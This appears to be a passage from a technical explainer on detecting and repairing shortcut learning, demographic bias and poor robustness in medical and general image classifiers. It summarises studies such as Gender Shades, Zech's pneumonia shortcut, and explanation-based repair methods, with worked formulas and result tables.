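Another option is to build the explanation into the network. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a network for chest X-rays that provides a global explanation for each diagnosis, as well as explanations of single images. Its developers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart, and the text was clearly legible in the global explanation for that condition. It also appeared faintly in the one for edema, a build-up of fluid, probably because the two conditions often occur together. The global explanations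 revealed the tag without anyone having to pick the right X-ray, but they depend on the network's design, so an engineer who receives a finished ResNet-50 can't use them.

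## Detecting bias against groups of people

A network that relies on a hospital tag or a red square can make errors on anyone's image, but one that relies on a person's skin colour, sex or age makes errors mainly on particular groups. Researchers can find out whether a network makes more errors for one group than another without explaining how it works, provided they have correctly labelled test images and a record of who belongs to which group. Interpretation may help with the harder task of finding out why the error rates differ.

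### Measuring the gap

A group's error rate is the number of errors the network makes on its members divided by the number of members tested, and the error-rate gap is the difference between two groups' rates. Suppose a network makes 40 errors on 800 patients in group A and 40 on 200 patients in group B. Its overall error rate is 8%, but the rates are 5% for group A and 20% for group B, a gap of 15 percentage points. With only 200 patients, the 95% confidence interval for group B runs from roughly 15% to 26%, so a small group may need more than its proportional share of the test images for a precise estimate.

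A network can have the same error rate for two groups and still miss more ill patients in one of them. Suppose each group has 100 patients, 20 of them ill, and the network makes ten errors in each. In group A it misses two ill patients and raises eight false alarms, and in group B it misses eight ill patients and raises two false alarms. The false-negative rate, the share of ill patients it misses, is then 10% in group A and 40% in group B. Studies of chest X-rays often report a similar figure, the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with a disease whom the network labels as having none.

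In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found a large gap in error rates between groups by measurement alone. In April and May 2017 they tested services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that label a face as male or female. Existing test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience), so they gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist placed each person on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin types, and Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The table shows error rates in per cent.

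| Service | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people tested and accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Dividing people by skin type or sex alone would have understated the problem, because Microsoft's error rate was 12.9% for all darker-skinned people and 10.7% for all women. The overall error rate also depends on the mix of people tested. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women. If Microsoft's error rate for each group stayed the same, its overall rate on a collection with IJB-A's mix would be about 2.2% instead of 6.3%.

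Image quality could not account for the whole gap. Portraits from the African parliaments tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were sharp and consistently lit. In this subset, Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and made no errors on anyone else. Buolamwini and Gebru did not determine the cause, which might be skin colour itself, or facial shapes and styles of presentation that were rare in the training data. The companies didn't disclose that data. Their services returned only a label, plus a confidence score in IBM's case, so outsiders could not compute gradients.

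### When explanations pointed to a cause

Selvaraju and colleagues investigated the cause of a similar problem with access to both the network and its training images. They fine-tuned VGG-16, which had been trained on ImageNet, to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each. The network did well on other search results, but its accuracy on their test images was only 82%. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network had mistaken several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. A rule based on gender alone would be right on 85.5% of such images, the average of the two figures.

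The researchers then added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, keeping the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. It was 90% accurate on a more balanced test set. In the examples they show, the new maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

The maps were useful here because they suggested what to count. A highlighted face alone doesn't show that gender was the cue, since a face also shows age and expression. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) points out that Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map, so it can also highlight places the network did not use. If a feature map is equally active on the face and the coat, but only the coat raises the score, the average is still positive and Grad-CAM highlights both.

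The skewed search results, the kind of errors and the improvement after rebalancing still make gender a convincing explanation. But Selvaraju and colleagues don't give separate error rates for men and women, so the experiment doesn't show how large the gap was or whether rebalancing closed it. They also don't make clear whether the 82% and the 90% come from the same test images.

Maps are a poor substitute for measuring the difference in accuracy between groups. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) tried to measure bias from Grad-CAM maps of doctors and nurses without using gender labels. Its measures use quantities such as the share of biased-looking maps that accompanied a wrong prediction. When the maps were imperfect, these measures greatly overestimated bias in an unbiased network, compared with the actual difference in accuracy between groups.

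Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, used example images instead of maps to look for bias in ImageNet classifiers. To choose the examples, they repeatedly made a tiny change to every pixel in the direction that raises the loss ℓ:

*x* ← *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓℓ)

If the network still classified an image correctly after ten such steps, they called the image a prototype, meaning a typical member of the class as the network had learned it. If the classification changed after one step, they called the image a criticism, meaning a poor fit to the class. For the class "basketball", they compared the people in a selection of these images with those in the training set.

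| "Basketball" images | At least one Black person | At least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 53% | 55% |
| Prototypes | 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | 20% | 90% |

The network seemed to associate Black people with basketball. To check this, Stock and Cisse found pairs of similar photographs online whose main visible difference was skin colour. In each pair, a ResNet-101 labelled the photograph of a Black person "basketball" and gave the other photograph a different label. This is stronger evidence than the prototypes but weaker than an intervention, because the photographs also differed in other ways and the researchers chose the pairs.

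They also applied LIME to one basketball photograph, but the result was ambiguous. In the text, they write that the most important segments show the player's jersey and skin colour, while in the caption they mention the writing on the jersey and then the ball.

Black and white people appeared about equally often in the basketball training images, so the imbalance must lie elsewhere. Stock and Cisse call the reasons unclear but suggest that Black people appear more often in this class than in others. *Women also Snowboard* (Hendricks, 2018) offers a similar explanation, that the dataset as a whole contains many more white people. For example, if Black people appeared in 53% of basketball images and 5% of other images, the presence of a Black person would multiply the odds of "basketball" by 53/5, or 10.6. If white people appeared in 55% and 40%, the presence of a white person would multiply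 the odds by only 55/40, or about 1.4.

Balancing a single class leaves this cue in place, and Hendricks considers balancing every possible combination infeasible. The doctor and nurse network had only two classes, which may be why rebalancing helped so much. Meister (2023) notes in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* that balancing the numbers of men and women has not been enough to remove bias, and that some researchers have instead tried covering the people in the images.

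### A signal the maps could not locate

A person could see the suspected cue in the photographs of doctors and basketball players, but radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained convolutional networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen member of a group higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

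On three large collections of chest X-rays, the AUCs for Asian, Black and white patients were 0.97 to 0.99. They were still 0.91 to 0.98 when the researchers tested each network on a collection it had not been trained on. Other networks reached 0.81 on mammograms and 0.96 on chest CT scans.

Known differences between the groups explained little of this. Body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, disease labels at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build at most 0.65. However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75, so disease may explain part of the performance, although equalising the data may also have left fewer images to learn from.

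Gichoya and colleagues then degraded or cropped the chest X-rays to find out where the information was.

| Change to the chest X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Clipping the brightest pixels to remove bone density | 0.95–0.96 for Black patients |
| Reducing the image to 160 × 160 pixels | Above 0.95 |
| Reducing it to 4 × 4 pixels | Better than chance |
| Adding noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurring | 0.64–0.72 |
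| Using only one ninth of the image | Almost unchanged in most cases |
| Covering the regions highlighted by attribution maps | At least 0.67 |

They also filtered the images to keep only coarse shapes or only fine detail. The networks still did well on fine-detail images that the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise as X-rays.

Gichoya and colleagues describe the attribution maps as "non-contributory", because no region consistently accounted for the predictions. Covering the highlighted regions lowered the AUC, so the maps probably marked pixels that mattered, though the AUC may also have fallen because the covered images were unlike ordinary X-rays. The maps did not show what property of those pixels the networks used.

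Race may be harder to detect in other kinds of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) found that networks could predict age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly, and experiments suggested that the networks relied on known confounders.

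A small formula shows why a map of locations fails when a signal is spread over the image. Divide an X-ray into nine patches and suppose that the network's score for a group is the largest of the nine patch values:

*s* = max(*v*₁, …, *v*₉)

If every patch has the value 2, the score is 2. Covering any one patch leaves the score at 2, so occlusion assigns zero to every patch even though the network depends entirely on this signal. The Shapley value, with hidden patches set to 0, gives each patch 2/9. Both maps are correct but uniform, so neither helps a viewer identify the signal.

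Maps have a different problem when a demographic signal comes from the same place as legitimate evidence. Suppose a disease score is *s* = *d* + *g*, where *d* is evidence of disease in the lung and *g* is a contribution from signs of the patient's age in the same region. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values add up in the same way, so the region's attribution is

*A* = *A*_d + *A*_g

A network that uses age can have the same attribution map as one that doesn't. For example, an attribution of 0.5 could come entirely from disease, or 0.2 could come from disease and 0.3 from age. To tell the two networks apart, researchers have to vary one property while keeping the other fixed, or measure sensitivity to a named concept, as TCAV does.

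### Containing demographic information and using it

The networks that Gichoya and colleagues studied were trained to predict race. A network trained to detect disease may contain the same information without using it. Suppose it has two features, *a*₁ for disease and *a*₂ for race, and its disease score is 1 · *a*₁ + 0 · *a*₂. A second classifier, called a probe, could predict the patient's race perfectly from *a*₂, but changing *a*₂ would not change the disease score. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish any new disparities in performance. They also write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes, a claim their experiments did not test.

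Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied networks trained to detect disease in chest X-rays, eye images and skin images. They kept the networks' features fixed and trained a new final layer to predict demographic characteristics. The features contained considerable information about age, race and sex, and the networks' performance differed between groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports both demographic information and performance gaps in a large chest X-ray model trained on images and text. In five datasets, the model underdiagnosed groups such as women, younger patients and Black patients, with larger gaps than those of board-certified radiologists. These results show that demographic information and error gaps occur together, but not that one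 causes the other.

The demographic information might only reflect disease, since illnesses vary with age and sex. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) checked this by comparing patients with the same diagnosis. On average, 6.3 to 7.0 of its 13 detection methods still found demographic information. But three of the methods always gave a positive result, and without them the average was 3.3 to 4.0 out of 10. This is moderate evidence that disease is not the whole explanation. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim et al., 2026) points out that there is less direct evidence that containing this information leads to biased predictions.

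### Removing demographic information

One way to investigate that step is to remove the information and see whether the gaps shrink. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) did this with small classifiers trained on the fixed outputs of large pretrained image models. It removed age, sex and race together using LEACE, which alters the outputs so that no linear classifier can recover the chosen characteristics from the data used to fit LEACE. The table shows how many percentage points higher each group's underdiagnosis rate was than the comparison group's on chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection.

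| Group and comparison | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, compared with 60–80 | 16.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| 40–60, compared with 60–80 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Black patients, compared with white patients | 9.5 | 4.4 | 10.6 | 9.6 |

The age gaps shrank, while AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.02. With BiomedCLIP, however, patients of 80 and over went from 2.7 points below the comparison group to 3.5 points above it. The change in BiomedCLIP's racial gap was too uncertain to establish an improvement. All these figures are averages of only three training runs.

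The results suggest that the classifiers used information related to age, but some of it may have been relevant to the diagnosis, because LEACE may also remove signs of diseases that vary with age. The removal was also incomplete, since a nonlinear probe could still recover sex from RAD-DINO's altered outputs with an AUC of 0.994.

More complete removal can make matters worse. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, consider a network whose features have the same distribution in every group. It must then label the same share of each group as ill. Suppose 30% of group A and 10% of group B really are ill, and the network labels 20% of each as ill. It must miss patients amounting to at least 10% of group A and raise false alarms for at least 10% of group B. In general, if π₀ and π₁ are the shares of people who are ill, the two error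 rates satisfy

*e*₀ + *e*₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

A less restrictive requirement is that the features have the same distribution among ill people in both groups, and likewise among healthy people. The groups can then have different rates of illness, but their false-negative and false-positive rates are equal. This requirement can still conflict with calibration, which means that among patients with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30% are ill.

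Parikh and colleagues tested both requirements on CheXpert after removing half of the women with the disease from the data, to make prevalence differ between the sexes. In the table, the error gap is the difference between men and women in true-positive and false-positive rates. The calibration gap is the difference between men and women in how far the average predicted risk is from the actual rate of disease. Both gaps are in percentage points.

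| Training | Edema: error gap | Edema: calibration gap | Enlarged heart: error gap | Enlarged heart: calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Same features overall | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Same features within each diagnosis | 2 | 7 | 1 | 5 |

Both requirements reduced the error gap, but the predicted risks became less comparable between women and men. A probe could still recover the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.64, down from 0.98, so the removal was only partial. On Dutch, a tabular dataset, the overall requirement reduced the probe almost to chance, and the error gap rose from 5 to 31 points. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits because their methods had failed to remove all the demographic information. Training for worst-group accuracy avoids this problem because it targets the errors and doesn't require the groups' features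 to match.

A network that satisfies one of these requirements at one hospital may not satisfy it at another. If rates of illness change, features that had the same overall distribution across groups no longer do. In a simulation of such a change, the gap between groups in the share of positive predictions rose from 2 to 19 points. The requirement within each diagnosis held up better, with error gaps of 5 points before the change and 3 after. But it holds up only if each group's ill patients look the same in the images from both hospitals, and so do its healthy patients. A different scanner could change how they look.

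Askari and Golnari attribute to the 2024 study by Yang and colleagues the finding that gaps may also differ between hospitals. In their own experiments on a second collection, from the US National Institutes of Health, patients aged 40 to 60 again had a higher underdiagnosis rate than those aged 60 to 80, by 5.7 to 9.8 points. Women's rate was 0.8 to 4.1 points higher than men's, whereas on CheXpert the difference was close to zero. The second collection has no race labels, so they could not measure a racial gap.

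## Robustness when conditions change

When a network moves to a new hospital, it can lose accuracy for all its patients, and an ordinary test can't predict the loss because the test images come from the old hospital. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured this effect with 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested it on X-rays outside the training data. The table shows the AUC for pneumonia.

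| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The networks trained at a single site did significantly worse at the other training site than at their own. Their AUCs also fell in Indiana, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so these AUCs are uncertain by about 0.08 in either direction.

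The 0.931 in the last row looks like a great success for pooling the data. But within each hospital, the network trained on both collections was about as good as the one trained there alone. The higher figure comes from comparing patients across hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. In the two collections together, 91.5% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, but only 20.1% of those without it did. Someone who ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, with ties counting as half, would get an AUC of

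(1 + 0.915 − 0.201) / 2 = 0.857

Zech and colleagues computed a score of 0.861 for this rule on their test images. The pooled network scored 0.815 in Indiana, no worse than the other two networks there, so pooling did not clearly harm it. But the internal test greatly overstated how well the network could separate ill from healthy patients at any one site.

### How the network could know the hospital

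To use this shortcut, a network must recognise the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do only that, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. They then divided 100 NIH images into seven-by-seven grids and computed how strongly each region indicated the source. On average, 35.7 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The corners were especially informative because radiology technicians place a metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side.

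These maps describe the network trained to recognise hospitals, so they don't show that the pneumonia network used the tokens. They suggest that erasing the tokens would not have been enough to hide the hospital, since most of the other regions also revealed it.

By manipulating the training data, Zech and colleagues found evidence that pneumonia networks exploit such information. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall prevalence of pneumonia was 5% in every group, but they varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

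| Prevalence at NIH | Prevalence at Mount Sinai | AUC on both hospitals together | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the internal test. Its results in Indiana fell, although with so few cases this drop is less certain than the widening gap between the internal and Indiana results.

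Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

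### Texture and shape

Conditions can also change because of fog, sensor noise or a poor camera. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, traced some of the resulting errors to a reliance on texture. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface appearance of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People and networks assigned each image to one of 16 categories. The shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that matched either cue:

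shape bias = *N*_shape / (*N*_shape + *N*_texture)

The share of answers that matched an image's shape rather than its texture was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. This share excludes answers that matched neither, which were common because some images were hard to recognise.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. It was also more robust to noise, changes of contrast and every other distortion they tried except blur, although none of these distortions appeared in its training images. On ordinary photographs, the correct class was among the network's top five predictions 82.6% of the time, compared with 92.9% after normal training. Training on both kinds of image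 almost eliminated this loss and reduced the error score on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 image corruptions, from 76.7 to 69.3.

They credit the improvement to the use of shape, but the network had also seen far more varied images, which might help by itself. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) cites later work suggesting that repainting can improve robustness independently of shape bias, and that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a network generalises.

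Burgert and colleagues also dispute the texture bias itself. In the conflicting images, the texture often covered the background as well as the object, and it included pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a six-by-six grid. They disrupted texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges.

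| | Texture reduced | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | – | – | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | – | – | 65% |
| People | – | – | 76% |

By this test, the older ResNet-50 depended mainly on local shape, and better training more than doubled the accuracy it kept. But the changes to the images were not equally strong. In the paper's measurements at similar settings, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Comparing columns is therefore less informative than comparing networks. The researchers also chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence.

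The two experiments can both be right, because the first measures which cue the network relies on more when cues conflict, and the second measures how well it performs without one of them. Suppose texture contributes 3 to the correct class score, shape contributes 2, and the network needs a score of at least 1 to recognise the object. The network then follows texture when the two cues conflict, but still recognises the object by its shape when the texture is removed. The second experiment is closer to what a developer needs for predicting performance under new conditions, provided that the test removes what those conditions will remove. The cues a network relies on may also depend on the field, as Burgert and colleagues report that networks for medical images relied more on colour.

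### Repairs that use explanations

A developer who has found a cue can try to reduce the network's reliance on it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed a direct way to do this in 2017, called Right for the Right Reasons. For each training image, someone draws a mask *A* that is 1 on the pixels that should not matter, such as a hospital tag, and 0 elsewhere. Training then minimises

*L* = −ln *p*_y + λ₁ Σᵢ (*A*ᵢ · ∂/∂*x*ᵢ Σₖ ln *p*ₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

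The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss for the correct class *y*. The second penalises sensitivity to the masked pixels, and the third is a common penalty on large weights θ. If the derivative in the second term is 0.5 at a tag pixel and 0.8 at a lung pixel, only the tag pixel adds to the loss, by 0.25λ₁.

With two classes, the derivative in the penalty equals (1 − 2*p*) times the derivative of the difference between the class scores, where *p* is the predicted probability of one class. The penalty is therefore strongest when the network is confident and zero when *p* is 50%. Because it relies on a gradient, it misses saturated cues, which are so strong that changing them slightly has no effect. A mask also can't separate two cues in the same place, such as signs of disease and of age in the same part of the lung.

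Class artifact compensation (ClArC) methods avoid masks by looking for the cue inside the network. They start with images from a single class, some with the cue and some without, and record the values *a* that each image produces in a chosen layer. The difference between the two groups' average values, scaled to length 1, gives the direction *v*. A linear classifier can also supply this direction, as in TCAV. The images come from a single class because otherwise the direction would also include the difference between classes.

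Projective ClArC, or P-ClArC, which Anders and colleagues introduced, removes whatever an image has in this direction and puts in the average for images without the cue. If *z* is the average of their layer values, the corrected values are

*a*′ = *a* − *v* (*v* · (*a* − *z*))

Suppose the cue's direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8), the average is *z* = (1, 2) and an image's values are *a* = (4, 1). The image exceeds the average by 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1 in the cue's direction, so the projection subtracts 1 × *v* and leaves (3.4, 0.2). The developer can then train the later layers a little more, but must keep the earlier ones fixed, or the network may learn to represent the cue in a different direction. The projection applies to every image, so it also discards useful evidence if the real feature lies partly in the cue's direction.

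Right Reason ClArC, or RR-ClArC, by Dreyer and colleagues (2024), keeps the layer values and changes the loss instead:

*L* = *L*_CE + λ (∇ₐ[*m* · *s*(*a*)] · *v*)²

*L*_CE is the cross-entropy loss, *s*(*a*) is the list of class scores, and *m* weights each class, so a developer can exempt a class for which the cue is legitimate. The expression in brackets is the sensitivity that TCAV measures. A sensitivity of 0.28 adds 0.078λ to the loss, and training continues until the network responds less to the cue.

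Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is a version of an image with a small, meaningful change that alters the network's answer. For a network that detects smiles, the change might be to the mouth. If the change is to a watermark in the corner instead, the network probably relies on the watermark. The changed image must also look realistic, because otherwise the method may find a faint pattern of noise that alters the answer but doesn't help a person understand the network.

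Bender and colleagues introduced CFKD in 2023. It works in four steps:

1. A generative model trained on the same images changes each one until the network's answer changes.
2. A teacher, meant to be a human expert, decides whether the real class has changed too.
3. If it hasn't, the new image goes into the training set with its original label. In the example, this adds unsmiling faces with the watermark that the network associates with smiles.
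4. The network trains on the enlarged set.

CFKD doesn't require anyone to label the cue, and it can create combinations of class and cue that are missing from the data. But each counterfactual takes a lot of computation, and the teacher must be able to judge it.

### Repairs without explanations

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, targets worst-group accuracy. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, while Group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

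min_θ max_g *L*_g(θ)

Switching abruptly between groups makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues, who developed the method for deep networks, gave each group a weight *q*_g. After each step, they multiplied it by exp(η*L*_g) and rescaled the group weights to add up to 1. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 2.1. With η = 0.1, the weights become 0.45 and 0.55 after one step. If the losses stayed the same, they would reach 0.12 and 0.88 after ten. The method requires a group label for every training image. It also fails if the network memorises the few images in the smallest group, because their loss then falls without changing how the network classifies new images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a strong penalty on large network weights and stopped training early.

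Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), by Kirichenko and colleagues, changes only the last layer. In the formula *s*_c = Σₖ *w*_ck *a*ₖ + *b*_c, it keeps the features *a*ₖ and learns new values for *w*_ck and *b*_c from a small set with equally many images from every group. This can work only if the network has already learned features for the real object but gives them too little weight. The balanced set should contain only images the network has not trained on, and the number of such images in the smallest group limits the size of the set.

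### Comparing the repairs

Delzer and Bender compared P-ClArC, RR-ClArC, CFKD, Group DRO and DFR when images are scarce and the cue is strong. They did not test Right for the Right Reasons. They used five datasets:

| Dataset | What the network must recognise | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Whether a person is smiling | How opaque a watermark is |
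| CelebA Blond | Whether a person is blond | Whether the person is labelled male |
| Camelyon17 | Breast cancer in tissue samples | Colour cast typical of a hospital |
| Follicles | Maturity of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle |

For each of the first four datasets, they made two versions with 1,000 images. The symmetric version has the same group shares as the earlier example of waterbirds and landbirds. In the asymmetric version, the cue appears in half the images of one class but is almost always absent from the other, so there is only one small group. In both versions, each small group had 8 images for training and 2 for validation, the step used to choose between versions of a network. They left the 1,507 images in Follicles in their natural proportions.

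They trained a ResNet-18 on each version and then applied every repair method to the same network. Before repair, the networks could score very high on validation images with the same bias as the training images. On symmetric Camelyon17, for example, the network classified 99% of the validation images correctly, but its worst-group accuracy on the test images was 9.2%. The next table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent when the methods that need group labels were given the true labels.

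| Dataset | Before repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
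| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |

Averaged over the nine rows, worst-group accuracy rose from 22% to 63% with CFKD, 61% with RR-ClArC, 48% with either Group DRO or P-ClArC, and 36% with DFR. CFKD had the highest accuracy in four rows and RR-ClArC in three. But CFKD made the network worse on asymmetric Camelyon17, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why. They thought the counterfactuals looked plausible but were not experts on tissue samples.

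Some of the differences are too small to mean much. The smallest group in the Blond test set has 165 images, which gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Follicles has only about 150 test images in total, which is probably why four methods have the same value.

The comparison also favoured CFKD in some respects. Bender, one of the two researchers, had led the development of CFKD and of the program that generates its counterfactuals. The teacher was a second network trained on data without the bias, rather than a human expert, so CFKD indirectly benefited from images that the other methods never received. A good human expert might do as well as this network, but the experiment didn't test that.

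The comparison, however, put DFR and Group DRO at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender had DFR reuse images from the original training set. On most datasets, the network already classified all 32 images correctly, so there was almost no loss left to learn from. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images and the network had classified 81.6% of them correctly, DFR achieved the best result. Delzer and Bender also applied Group DRO to an already biased network, although developers normally use it from the start of training. The results are good evidence that explanation-based repairs can work with very few images, but weaker evidence that they are better when images are plentiful.

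### When nobody has labelled the groups

A developer rarely has the true group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the test with labels from SpRAy. They couldn't get usable labels for four of the nine versions, including both versions of Blond. The table shows worst-group accuracy for the other five. CFKD does not use group labels, so its results are the same as before.

| Dataset | Before repair | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
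|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 75.2 | 39.7 | 49.0 | 5.0 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 73.8 | 32.2 | 56.0 | 45.2 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 12.6 | 34.6 | 40.8 | 18.8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 34.7 | 32.2 | 38.6 | 57.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 45.8 | 66.7 | 59.3 | 66.7 |

On asymmetric Camelyon17, three of the four repairs made the network worse. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers, who knew which cue to look for, created the labels by plotting the maps in two dimensions and outlining the groups by hand. In some Camelyon17 plots, the images that stood out had a black bar across them, a cue the researchers had not planned. Plots for Blond often grouped people by background colour.

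The choice of the final network probably explains some of the changes between the tables that poor labels don't. SpRAy's labels for symmetric Squares were almost perfect, yet RR-ClArC's result rose from 53.6% to 75.2%. Delzer and Bender tried many settings and kept the network with the best average accuracy over the four groups on the validation images. When a group has only two images, getting one more right raises this average by 12.5 percentage points. If a search tries 100 networks that each classify only 30% of a small group correctly, about nine will get both of its validation images right by luck. For symmetric Smiling, one of RR-ClArC's 20 best-ranked candidates would have done about as well on average as the network chosen with true labels, but the mislabelled validation images led the researchers to pick another.

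### Benchmarks where ordinary training does as well

Other comparisons provide less support for using these repairs. Delzer and Bender cite five benchmark studies with mixed results, some of which found that ordinary training could match or beat the best specialised methods. In one of them, from 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested methods meant to help networks trained on some kinds of images, such as photographs, generalise to others, such as sketches. They found that none clearly outperformed carefully tuned ordinary training. These benchmarks did not include CFKD or RR-ClArC.

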